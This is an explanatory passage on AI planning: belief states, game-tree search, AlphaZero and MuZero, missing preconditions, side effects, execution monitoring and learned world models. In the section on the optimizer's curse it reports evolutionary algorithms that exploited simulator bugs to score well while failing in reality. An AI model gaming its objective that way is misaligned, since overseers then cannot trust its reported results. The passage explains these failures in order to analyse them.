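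Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a *belief state* b, a probability distribution over the states of the model. After each action and observation, it updates the distribution with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(a, s′, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o)

The sum over all previous states s is the probability of s′ before the observation. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o), the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

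For example, a parcel is equally likely to be in room A or room B. A sensor that is right 90% of the time reads "B". Nothing has moved, so the prediction is still 0.5 for each room, and the new belief that the parcel is in B is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

If a second, independent reading is also "B", the belief rises to about 0.99. If it is "A", the two readings cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

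Failed actions are evidence too. Suppose the robot takes one reading, then drives to room B and tries to pick up the parcel. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 if the parcel is there and does nothing if it isn't. After the attempt, a touch sensor that is never wrong shows that the gripper is empty.

| Where the parcel is | Belief before the attempt | Prediction after the attempt | Belief after the touch reading |
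|---|---|---|---|
| In the gripper | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Room B | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Room A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The gripper may have slipped, or the parcel may be in the other room. After a second failure, the planner's estimated probability that the parcel is in room B drops to 0.26, so room A is more likely.

A planner can also work out when an action is worth taking just to learn something. Suppose the robot stands in the middle of a corridor, ten moves from the room at either end. It has to reach the room with the parcel, and going to the wrong room first adds 20 moves. From where it stands, it can take as many sensor readings as it likes, each counting as one move.

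| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Go to either room without a reading | 20 |
| Take one reading and follow it | 13 |
| Take readings until one room is two ahead | 12.7 |
| Take readings until one room is three ahead | 13.8 |

The third policy is the best possible one. The readings are worth taking because they make the serious mistake less likely, so the robot investigates before it sets off, even without a rule requiring it to.

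The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its future choices. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even with two rooms, because the probability of room B can be any number from 0 to 1. In 1994, Cassandra and colleagues found the existing algorithms for optimal policies highly inefficient and developed a faster one. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a fuller account of the approach.

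### Opponents

An opponent is another source of uncertainty, but designers don't have to specify how likely each of the opponent's moves is. In chess, they usually assume that the opponent always chooses the move that is worst for the planner. A position's *minimax* value is then the value of the best move on the planner's turn, and of the move that is worst for the planner on the opponent's turn. If the search reaches the end of every possible game, the planner can guarantee at least this value, because an opponent's mistakes can't leave it worse off. For games with dice, the planner averages over the rolls as in an MDP.

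*Alpha–beta search* computes the same value without examining every move. Suppose the planner has found a move that guarantees a draw, then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to another move. It can skip the remaining replies to that move, since it will prefer the draw whatever they lead to.

Even so, no program can search from the opening to the end of every chess game. It has to stop after some number of moves and use an evaluation function to estimate who is better. This function does a similar job to a heuristic in classical planning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the open-source engine Stockfish did this at the time. People had chosen features such as the pieces on the board, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish multiplied each one by a weight, set partly by hand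 and partly by automatic tuning, and added up the results.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) can do without an evaluation function. It estimates how good a move is by playing many simulated games. Rémi Coulom introduced the name in 2006, and in the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a widely used version. The program stores a tree of positions, beginning with the current one, and repeats four steps:

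1. *Selection.* Start at the current position and follow moves through the tree, choosing each with the formula below, until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. *Expansion.* Make an untried move and add the resulting position to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* Play random moves from there until the game ends.
4. *Backpropagation.* Add the result to the statistics of every position on the path.

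For each move, the formula in *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) is

W / N + C · √(ln Nₚ / N)

N is the number of times the search has tried the move, W is the total reward from those tries, and Nₚ is the number of visits to the position before the move. The search picks the move with the highest score. The first term is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the search has rarely tried. C sets the balance between them and is often √2.

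Suppose the program has run 20 simulations from a position with three moves, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Move | Tries | Wins | W / N | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| b | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The next simulation tries move c, even though c lost both of its random games, because two games are too few to judge a move. If c loses again, its score falls to 1.42 and b is next. Over thousands of simulations, the second term matters less and most tries go to the strongest moves. The program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

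On the opponent's turns, the search selects moves that are good for the opponent. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes this as maximising and minimising at alternate levels of the tree. MCTS also works for MDPs, where the program draws each next state at random according to the probabilities in T. The model only has to simulate the next state, so the planner doesn't have to go through every state.

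However, random games are a poor guide in chess, because a random opponent will usually fail to punish a serious mistake, such as leaving the queen undefended. Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using traditional MCTS were much weaker than those using alpha–beta search.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network's evaluations. The same algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game. DeepMind supplied the rules, which AlphaZero uses during the search to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result.

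The network takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f(s). The vector p contains a probability for each move, which guides the search towards promising moves. The number v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. When the search reaches a new position, it uses v where ordinary MCTS would play a random game, so *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of similar systems, calls this step evaluation rather than simulation. During selection, AlphaZero favours moves with a high probability, a high average value and few visits so far.

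The network starts with random parameters and learns only from games that AlphaZero plays against itself:

1. For each move, run a search of 800 simulations. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. Choose a move with these probabilities and continue until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
3. Adjust the network so that p gets closer to π and v gets closer to z.
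4. Play more games with the adjusted network.

The adjustment in step 3 minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. Training works because a search with the network usually finds better moves than the network proposes alone. The network improves by imitating the search, which makes the next search stronger. For chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games and another 64 training the network.

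AlphaZero's network learns to estimate which moves are good and who will win, but AlphaZero doesn't learn its world model, unlike its successor MuZero. The supplied rules determine which position follows a move, and AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. A badly trained network would therefore lose games, but it couldn't move a rook diagonally, just as a poor heuristic can't make a classical planner put a parcel in the wrong room.

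### The matches against Stockfish

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. Chess24 reported that critics pointed out that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already searched and an unusual number of processor cores. They also pointed out that it had a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't save time for difficult positions.

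DeepMind ran a longer match in early 2018 that addressed most of these complaints. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero had the same number of cores plus four of Google's neural-network processors. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57%. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish.

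AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a book of prepared openings. The book helped Stockfish, which then won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018). The exact margin matters less than the fact that a program could reach this level with no chess knowledge beyond the rules, because DeepMind tested its own program and the two kinds of hardware are hard to compare.

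The strongest chess engine today, Stockfish, combines a neural network with alpha–beta search, although Silver and colleagues had reasonably suggested that MCTS suits neural networks better. Their reasoning was that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel out, while alpha–beta passes single values up the tree, so one large error can decide the move. Stockfish removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and now relies on a network small enough to run very quickly. The Stockfish team says version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

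Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. It was runner-up to Stockfish in six consecutive seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), up to 2025. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won its twelfth title in a row in the season that ended in April 2026, beating a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 to 41. Stockfish owes part of its strength to Leela, because the Stockfish team trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. All these engines are supplied with the rules of chess.

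### Uncertainty about the state and about the model

A correctly programmed model of chess can't be wrong about the game, because the rules define it. A robot's model of its environment can be wrong, but the methods above do not represent that possibility. Cassandra and colleagues assumed "a complete model of the environment", and the belief update takes T and Z as given. If the robot assigns probability 0.9 to being in room B, it assigns the remaining 0.1 to room A, which leaves none for a third room or for the possibility that the sensor is right only 60% of the time.

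Suppose again that someone has bolted p2 to the floor of room B. The robot stands next to it with an empty gripper and can observe every fluent in the model. The optimal policy is to pick up p2. When the attempt fails, the robot is in the same model state as before, so the policy gives the same action again. After a hundred failures in a row, which have a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰ in the model, the planner still calculates that it will need 1.25 more attempts on average.

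Designers can avoid this by turning a doubt about the model into a hidden fact within it. They could add a fluent *bolted(p2)*, give it an initial probability of 1%, and specify that picks always fail when it is true. The probability that p2 is bolted down then rises to 5% after one failure, 20% after two, 56% after three and 86% after four. At some point, the best policy is to stop trying, or to fetch a spanner if the model contains one. The same method works for an unknown success rate, with a separate set of states for each rate the designers consider possible. But the designers have to think of each possibility in advance and give it an initial probability above zero. If *bolted(p2)* started at zero, no number of failed picks could raise it. An observation that is impossible in every state would also make the update divide by zero.

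## What happens when the model is wrong or leaves something out?

The robot's plan fails on the bolted parcel because the model's *pick* action lacks the precondition that nothing holds the parcel down. A model can also give an action the wrong effects, or have no fluent for something the action changes. A missing precondition shows up when an action fails, but the robot may never detect a change that the model has no fluent for.

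### Missing preconditions

The designers could add "not bolted down" to the preconditions of *pick*, but the parcel might also be too heavy, too slippery or frozen to the floor. However long the list gets, someone can always think of another requirement. John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other.

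McCarthy explored the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual formal model describes a state by three numbers, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and a plan leads from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. McCarthy imagined a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream instead. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When shown the eleven crossings, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The three-number model rules out all of these possibilities, but it doesn't follow logically from the puzzle's text, which rules out none of them.

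McCarthy's proposed solution, *circumscription*, is a formal rule for assuming that nothing gets in the way except what the known facts require. Let A(P) be the known facts about some property P. For any property Φ, the rule says

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if Φ also fits the facts, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. P therefore applies to no more things than the facts require. Suppose P means "stuck to the floor", and the only known fact is that a third parcel, p3, is stuck. If Φ means "is p3", then Φ fits the facts and everything with Φ has P, so p3 is the only thing that is stuck and the robot can plan to pick up p2. If someone adds the fact that p2 is stuck too, "is p3" no longer fits the facts, so the conclusion doesn't follow, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact can never invalidate an old proof.

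A classical planner makes a similar assumption but can't withdraw it, because it treats an action as certain to work whenever the listed preconditions hold. McCarthy thought this was fine for puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. On a real river bank, he wrote, one would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. He also doubted that probabilities could replace this kind of assumption, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or sea monsters.

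The bridge is a missing action rather than a missing precondition, and a missing action makes an agent less capable than it could be. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the street. The cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds into moving. Their developers later added this knowledge.

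### Wrong effects

Suppose someone has tied p2 to p1 with string. When the robot carries p1 to room A in step 3, it drags p2 along, but in the model p2 is still in room B. Both parcels are where they should be after step 4, but a robot that follows the plan without looking will still drive back to room B, close its gripper on nothing, return and open the gripper again.

This mistake wastes only four actions. If the goal had been to fetch p1 and leave p2 in room B, the plan would have failed even though every action appeared to work. The designers could add a conditional effect for tied parcels, as with the briefcase and the paycheck, but they would also need effects for parcels that are stacked, glued together or leaning on each other. Listing all the indirect effects of an action is difficult, and researchers call this the *ramification problem*.

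### Changes that have no fluent

Suppose a vase stands in the doorway and the robot knocks it over on its first trip. F contains no fluents about vases, so the model's state after step 1 is the same whether the vase is intact or in pieces. The designers can't tell the planner to protect the vase until they add a fluent for it and specify which actions would break it.

A broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that a plan causes but that isn't part of the goal. The model represents some side effects, and a planner can try to avoid those. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this and illustrates it with a truck, a beaver and a raccoon on a grid. The truck's only goal is to reach a factory. It leaks oil into every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon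 may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells, but because cleaning isn't part of the goal, an ordinary planner sends it straight to the factory, which cuts the animals off from all three places.

An obvious remedy is to change as little as possible. Klassen and colleagues count a fluent side effect whenever a fluent ends up with a different value and the goal didn't specify the change. By this definition, even the parcel plan has two side effects, because at(p1, B) and at(p2, B) become false and the goal says only that the parcels should be in A. To find a plan with the fewest side effects, they rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it:

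1. The planner reaches the goal as usual and then takes a special action, *end*, after which the truck can't do anything more.
2. For every fluent outside the goal, the planner must then take a bookkeeping action. This is free if the fluent has its original value and costs 1 if it has changed.
3. All other actions are free, so the cheapest plan is the one with the fewest side effects.

On the grid, this reduced the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13, but the animals were still cut off from all three places. On another problem, in which robots paint floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan, so the number of changes is evidently a poor measure of harm.

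Klassen and colleagues therefore also had the planner count the goals that other agents can no longer reach. Once the truck is at the factory, the rewritten problem copies the state. The planner then tries to reach each of the animals' goals from that state, restoring it after each attempt. Each goal it gives up adds a penalty of 1, or more if the designers weight that goal more heavily. The resulting plan cleans some cells on the way and leaves only one goal out of reach. Finding it took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan. Another version protects the routes the animals already plan to take, since an animal might otherwise reach its goal only by a detour.

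The method works here because the designers wrote fluents for oil and specified that oil blocks animals. Without those details, the direct route would have looked harmless. Klassen and colleagues point out that people usually write planning domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. They suggest this may be why planning researchers had paid little attention to side effects.

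The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as a change in the real world, whether or not the model predicts it. To avoid side effects that the model can't represent, the paper mentions generating several different plans and letting a person choose. Someone who knows about the vase can pick a plan that avoids the doorway, if any of the plans do, but checking plans takes time that people don't always have.

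### Feedback from users

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that every model of a complex real-world setting is incomplete, whether people wrote it or a program learned it from data. They describe a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians, which is optimal if its model includes travel time but not wet pedestrians. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. It was also carrying out its task, possibly optimally given the information it had.

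A robot with better sensors may detect that it has scratched a wall but still have no information that people dislike scratches. Saisubramanian and colleagues had earlier proposed a method in which users penalise the agent for unwanted effects. The agent adds the penalties to its model and looks for a policy that minimises them while staying within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on its task. The researchers don't consider the method suitable for safety-critical effects, because the task takes priority over avoiding them.

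Penalties can partly make up for a missing fluent. The parcel robot could learn that driving through the doorway carries a penalty, even if its model doesn't include the vase. But the model couldn't represent that only the first trip does damage, because its state is the same before and after the vase breaks.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

It might seem that a small mistake in a large model would rarely matter, because most plans don't depend on it. But a planner doesn't choose plans at random. Suppose the designers of the parcel model forgot to write that *pick* deletes *free*. The gripper is then still free after picking up p1, so the robot can pick up p2 as well and carry both parcels at once:

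move(A, B), pick(p1, B), pick(p2, B), move(B, A), drop(p1, A), drop(p2, A)

This plan has six actions, and every six-step plan depends on the mistake. The eight-step plan that works in the building is still valid in the faulty model, but a planner that looks for the shortest plan will never return it. If the designers had made the opposite mistake and given a useful action too many preconditions, the planner would have returned a longer plan that avoids the action. Search therefore tends to select plans that model errors make look better than they are.

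The same thing happens when the errors are random. Suppose a planner estimates the values of n equally good options, and its errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. The table shows the average error of the chosen option.

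| Options compared | Average overestimate of the chosen option, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Searching still helps, though. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 options has an estimate about 4.6 above the average. Half of that is error, so the option is actually about 2.3 better than one chosen at random.

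Errors in a planning model are usually not independent, because every plan that uses a faulty action shares its fault. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to find a plan that relies on that fault.

Evolutionary algorithms provide many examples. They repeatedly modify candidate designs or programs and keep the ones that score best, usually in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who used them. In one, a researcher was evolving a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore scored the landings as perfectly gentle, although the force would have destroyed a real aircraft. In another, simulated swimming creatures twitched small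 body parts very fast. At that speed, the simulator's rounding of motion into time steps produced errors that added up to free energy, which propelled the creatures through the water.

These anecdotes show that an algorithm can exploit a simulator without understanding it. Neither algorithm contained any representation of a bug, and both kept whatever scored well. Researchers remembered these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how often such exploitation happens.

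### Execution monitoring and replanning

The oldest remedy is to check during execution whether the plan can still work. In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described how the robot Shakey did this with a program called PLANEX. For each step, the program listed the facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. Before acting, it looked for the latest step whose conditions were all true and continued from there. If no step qualified, the robot needed a new plan.

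A program can calculate such conditions by working backwards from the goal, an operation called *regression*. If the facts φ must hold after action a, and a deletes none of them, then the facts that must hold before it are

R(φ, a) = (φ \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

In the parcel problem, the last action, step 8, is drop(p2, A). It adds at(p2, A), so that fact can be removed from the goal, and it requires the robot to be in room A holding p2. The necessary facts before step 8 are therefore at(p1, A), robot-at(A) and holding(p2). Klassen and colleagues use the same operation to turn an animal's plan into a policy that still works after small disturbances. In the parcel problem, the conditions for each step are the complete state before it, because every fluent matters. In a larger model, the conditions would leave out irrelevant facts, such as which lights are on.

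Here is how a monitor with reliable sensors would handle some surprises:

- The gripper slips in step 2. The conditions for step 2 are still true, so the robot tries again.
- Someone carries p1 to room A while the robot is driving to room B. The conditions for step 6 are now true, so the robot skips ahead and picks up p2.
- The robot drags p2 along on a string in step 3. It is now in room A holding p1, with p2 beside it, which matches no step. The planner makes a new plan from this state, and it has a single action, drop(p1, A).

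In the last case, the model is still wrong about string, but the robot recovers because the model can describe the unexpected result. Monitoring is less useful for the bolted parcel. The conditions for step 6 stay true after every failed attempt, and replanning with the same model changes nothing. The broken vase doesn't trigger the monitor.

### Agents that repair their model

To stop trying to lift a bolted parcel, the robot has to change its model or hand the problem to someone who can. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe HYDRA, a framework first published in 2024 for agents that do this themselves. HYDRA starts with a supplied model in PDDL+, a version of PDDL that can also describe continuous processes such as motion. It works roughly as follows:

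1. The agent plans with its current model and predicts what should happen.
2. While acting, it compares its predictions with its observations.
3. If they diverge enough, it searches through possible changes to the model, guided by heuristics, for one that makes it competent in the new conditions.
4. It plans again with the repaired model.

Mohan and colleagues built agents that search for repairs to their models in three test domains: balancing a pole on a cart, a game similar to Angry Birds, and a task in Minecraft. For the parcel robot, such a search might try lowering the success rate of *pick* or adding a precondition that excludes p2. Either change would explain the failures, and the robot would need more experience to choose between them. An agent that changes its model this way no longer has a purely supplied model, though it still starts from one instead of learning everything from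 scratch. It can also make only the kinds of changes its search includes, so an agent whose search only adjusts numbers will never add a fluent for vases.

Testing such agents fairly is difficult, because designers who know what the surprise will be can prepare for it. The US defence research agency DARPA therefore separated designers from evaluators in a programme called SAIL-ON, which ran from 2019 to 2023 with ten design teams and six evaluation teams. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe the types of surprise with examples from chess. Captured pieces might return to the board after a delay, or all pieces might move forward one square every three turns. The evaluators introduced a change partway through a series of trials, without warning, and compared the agent's later performance with that of a standard agent before the change:

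reaction performance = (new agent's performance after the change) / (standard agent's performance before the change)

A value of 1 means that the new agent performs as well after the change as the standard agent did before it.

Holder and colleagues report that agents' performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting the change accurately, and that describing what had changed did not significantly improve adaptation. Some agents did well without adapting, because their methods didn't depend on the details that had changed. These findings come from games, simulations and recognition tasks, where a failed experiment does little harm, whereas a robot that has to learn by experiment which actions break things will do some damage in the process.

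### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a planning system called the Remote Agent control a spacecraft, Deep Space 1, as an experiment. Ground controllers normally write detailed sequences of commands for a spacecraft, but the Remote Agent received only goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation. Its onboard planner used models that the designers had supplied to plan activities that would meet these goals. Its executive carried out the plans, and a third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its parts.

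In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report that the developers found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months of testing on simulators. Some problems came from wrong assumptions in the tests. For example, the planner's tests assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. In most of the problems found late, the planner worked correctly but couldn't find a plan within its time limit. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the difficult cases and calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times.

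When the experiment started, the planner's search immediately took a different course from the one it had taken on the ground, because the spacecraft had a slightly different file of asteroid goals. The resulting plan was still correct. Later, the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. When the planned shutdown failed, the planner responded as intended, with a new plan that left the camera on.

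Early on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The cause was a flaw in the executive's code. Two of its *threads*, parts of a program that run at the same time, needed to communicate in a particular order, but the code did not enforce it. When the wrong thread got ahead, each waited for the other and neither could continue. This had not happened in thousands of similar situations on the ground. The controllers stopped the experiment, although the spacecraft was never in apparent danger.

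The team wrote a correction, but the project's managers didn't want to send it to the spacecraft with so little testing. They instead ran a new six-hour scenario on Friday with the old code and a contingency plan. This time, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly stopped its startup commands, but its internal record no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and Nayak and colleagues report that the two runs together met all the experiment's objectives.

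A perfect model would not have prevented either failure. In the first case, the plan was fine, but the program that carried it out got stuck. In the second, a missing message left the agent with a wrong record of the current state.

### What a proof of correctness covers

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of approaching Soviet missiles. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

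In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith concludes that a mathematical proof that the system's program was correct could not have prevented the false alarm. To build a program, designers first choose a model that includes some features of the world and ignores the rest. They then write a *specification*, which states what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which states how. Both use the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification, but it does not show whether the model fits the world. Smith thought computer scientists should call this "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

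Even the specification may fail to express what people want. Smith imagines a program that should split a number C into two factors, and its specification requires that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The proof that it meets the specification is valid, but the designers forgot to exclude the number itself. After they exclude 1, the program could still return −1 and −14.

A proof that a planner is sound shows only that its plans are correct according to the model. Simulations have the same limitation, since a simulator is also built from a model. According to Smith, only experience in the actual setting tests whether the model fits the world.

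The designers could have added the moon to the model once they had thought of it, and a proof could then have covered moonrise. But the new model would still leave things out, and the new proof would not show whether those things mattered. How serious this is depends on the domain. Smith accepts that warehouse inventories and flight paths are relatively easy to model, because people have already defined most of the relevant objects and relationships. He also applies the argument to human reasoning, which relies on incomplete models too. He objected to plans for automated missile launches partly because they would leave only seconds for a decision, whether a person or a computer made it.

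Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, later made a similar argument in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, formal verification does not check for the main cause of these accidents.

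Proofs can still prevent failures inside the program. Nayak and colleagues saw the Remote Agent's deadlock as a strong reason to develop formal verification for flight software. Trying to prove that the two threads could never wait for each other would have exposed the missing protection before launch. The program at the Greenland station responded to radar echoes as specified when the moon rose, and a proof would have shown at most that it would do so.

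## How does an agent that learns its own model differ?

HYDRA's agents start with a supplied model and repair it. Other agents start with little or no model and infer one from data. Such a learner chooses among a set of candidate models, its *hypothesis class*, and can only come to believe what at least one candidate describes. The class can be small, as when a program fills in preconditions and effects for a fixed list of fluents. It is larger for a neural network that learns its own representation of the state, and largest for AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every model a computer could run.

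### Filling in a fixed vocabulary

Suppose the designers of the parcel model have listed the fluents and actions but don't know the preconditions and effects. They do have recordings of a person operating the robot. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents a way to learn the preconditions and effects from such recordings. The method is meant to produce plans that never fail, for settings where a failure would do too much harm or the agent can't replan.

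Their method builds on an algorithm that Stern and Juba published in 2017. Here a precondition can require a fluent to be true or to be false. For each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. Assume that the action requires every fluent to be both true and false, and that it has no effects. Nothing can meet these preconditions, so the planner can't use the action yet.
2. For each recorded use of the action, delete every precondition that did not hold beforehand.
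3. Whenever a fluent changed during the action, add the change to the effects.

One recording of pick(p1, B), the second step of the eight-step plan, is enough to learn the action's effects. But the algorithm keeps the entire state before the action as the precondition, including the fact that p2 was in room B, so the learned model lets the robot pick up p1 only while p2 is still there. A second recording, in which someone fetched p2 first, removes this condition.

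The strict preconditions also handle effects that the recordings can't reveal. Suppose the robot's lamp was on before and after every recorded *pick*. *Pick* might switch the lamp on or have no effect on it. The learned model allows *pick* only when the lamp is already on, so the lamp will be on afterwards in either case.

Juba and colleagues call a learned model *safe* if, whenever it allows an action, the real model also allows it and gives the same result. The algorithm always produces a safe model, so every plan that a sound planner makes with it will work. However, the planner loses completeness, because it may find no plan for a task that it could solve with the real model. Juba and colleagues proved that this loss is as small as possible, since no other safe model that fits the same recordings allows more.

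Learning every concrete action separately takes a lot of data. A robot with a hundred parcels and ten rooms has 2,000 pick and drop actions. The 2021 method instead learns pick(p, r) once for all parcels and rooms. The preconditions of *pick* can mention only the parcel and room involved, so the other parcel's location can't be one of them, and one recording of *pick* is enough. The number of recordings needed grows in proportion to the possible size of this general model and doesn't depend on the number of objects. In tests on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, the method recovered the real model from at most two recordings in each domain.

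All this assumes that the environment is a classical planning domain in the given vocabulary. Each action must have one definite outcome, the agent must observe every fluent, and there can be no conditional effects. Competition domains are built to satisfy this assumption. Juba and colleagues consider it reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors, but the bolted parcel violates it. Given a recording of someone lifting p1, the 2021 method lets the robot plan to pick up p2 as well, and the plan fails. The 2017 algorithm would not have allowed this without a recording of someone lifting p2. Neither could learn about the vase in the doorway, because the recordings contain no fluent for it.

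### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, has no list of fluents. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It learns three functions together:

- h turns the observations so far into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
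- f estimates move probabilities and the value of a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's search works much like AlphaZero's, but it calls g wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the current position only. In positions reached during the search, it relies on having learned that illegal moves don't occur. A badly trained MuZero could therefore waste its search on lines in which a rook moves diagonally, although it could not play such a move.

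To train, MuZero takes a position from a past game and applies g to the next five moves played. It then adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the rewards received, the values match the later results, and the move probabilities match those from the search. The hidden state does not have to describe the board or the screen. If broken vases affected the reward or the best move, MuZero could come to represent them even if none of its designers had thought of vases. Otherwise, training would not make it track them.

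MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, for which it had no rules at all. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Because it never reached a reward, it had no data from which to learn to predict one.

### Learned models in 2025 and 2026

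*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as video frames, from models that, like MuZero's, predict a hidden state. It also covers *world-action models*, which learn to predict and to act together, and language models that may serve as world models although nobody designed them for that.

Dreamer is an agent with a hidden-state model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested its third version on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. This version was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer learns its behaviour mostly from sequences its own model generates, so it needs less experience in the game itself.

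*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden-state model that Meta trained on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. Using this model, arms in two laboratories could pick up objects and put them down, although the training data came from neither laboratory. The planner compared the hidden states predicted for different actions with the hidden state of a picture of the goal. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, predicts observations rather than hidden states. It generates video of a landscape that a user can walk around in, and the landscape stays consistent for a few minutes.

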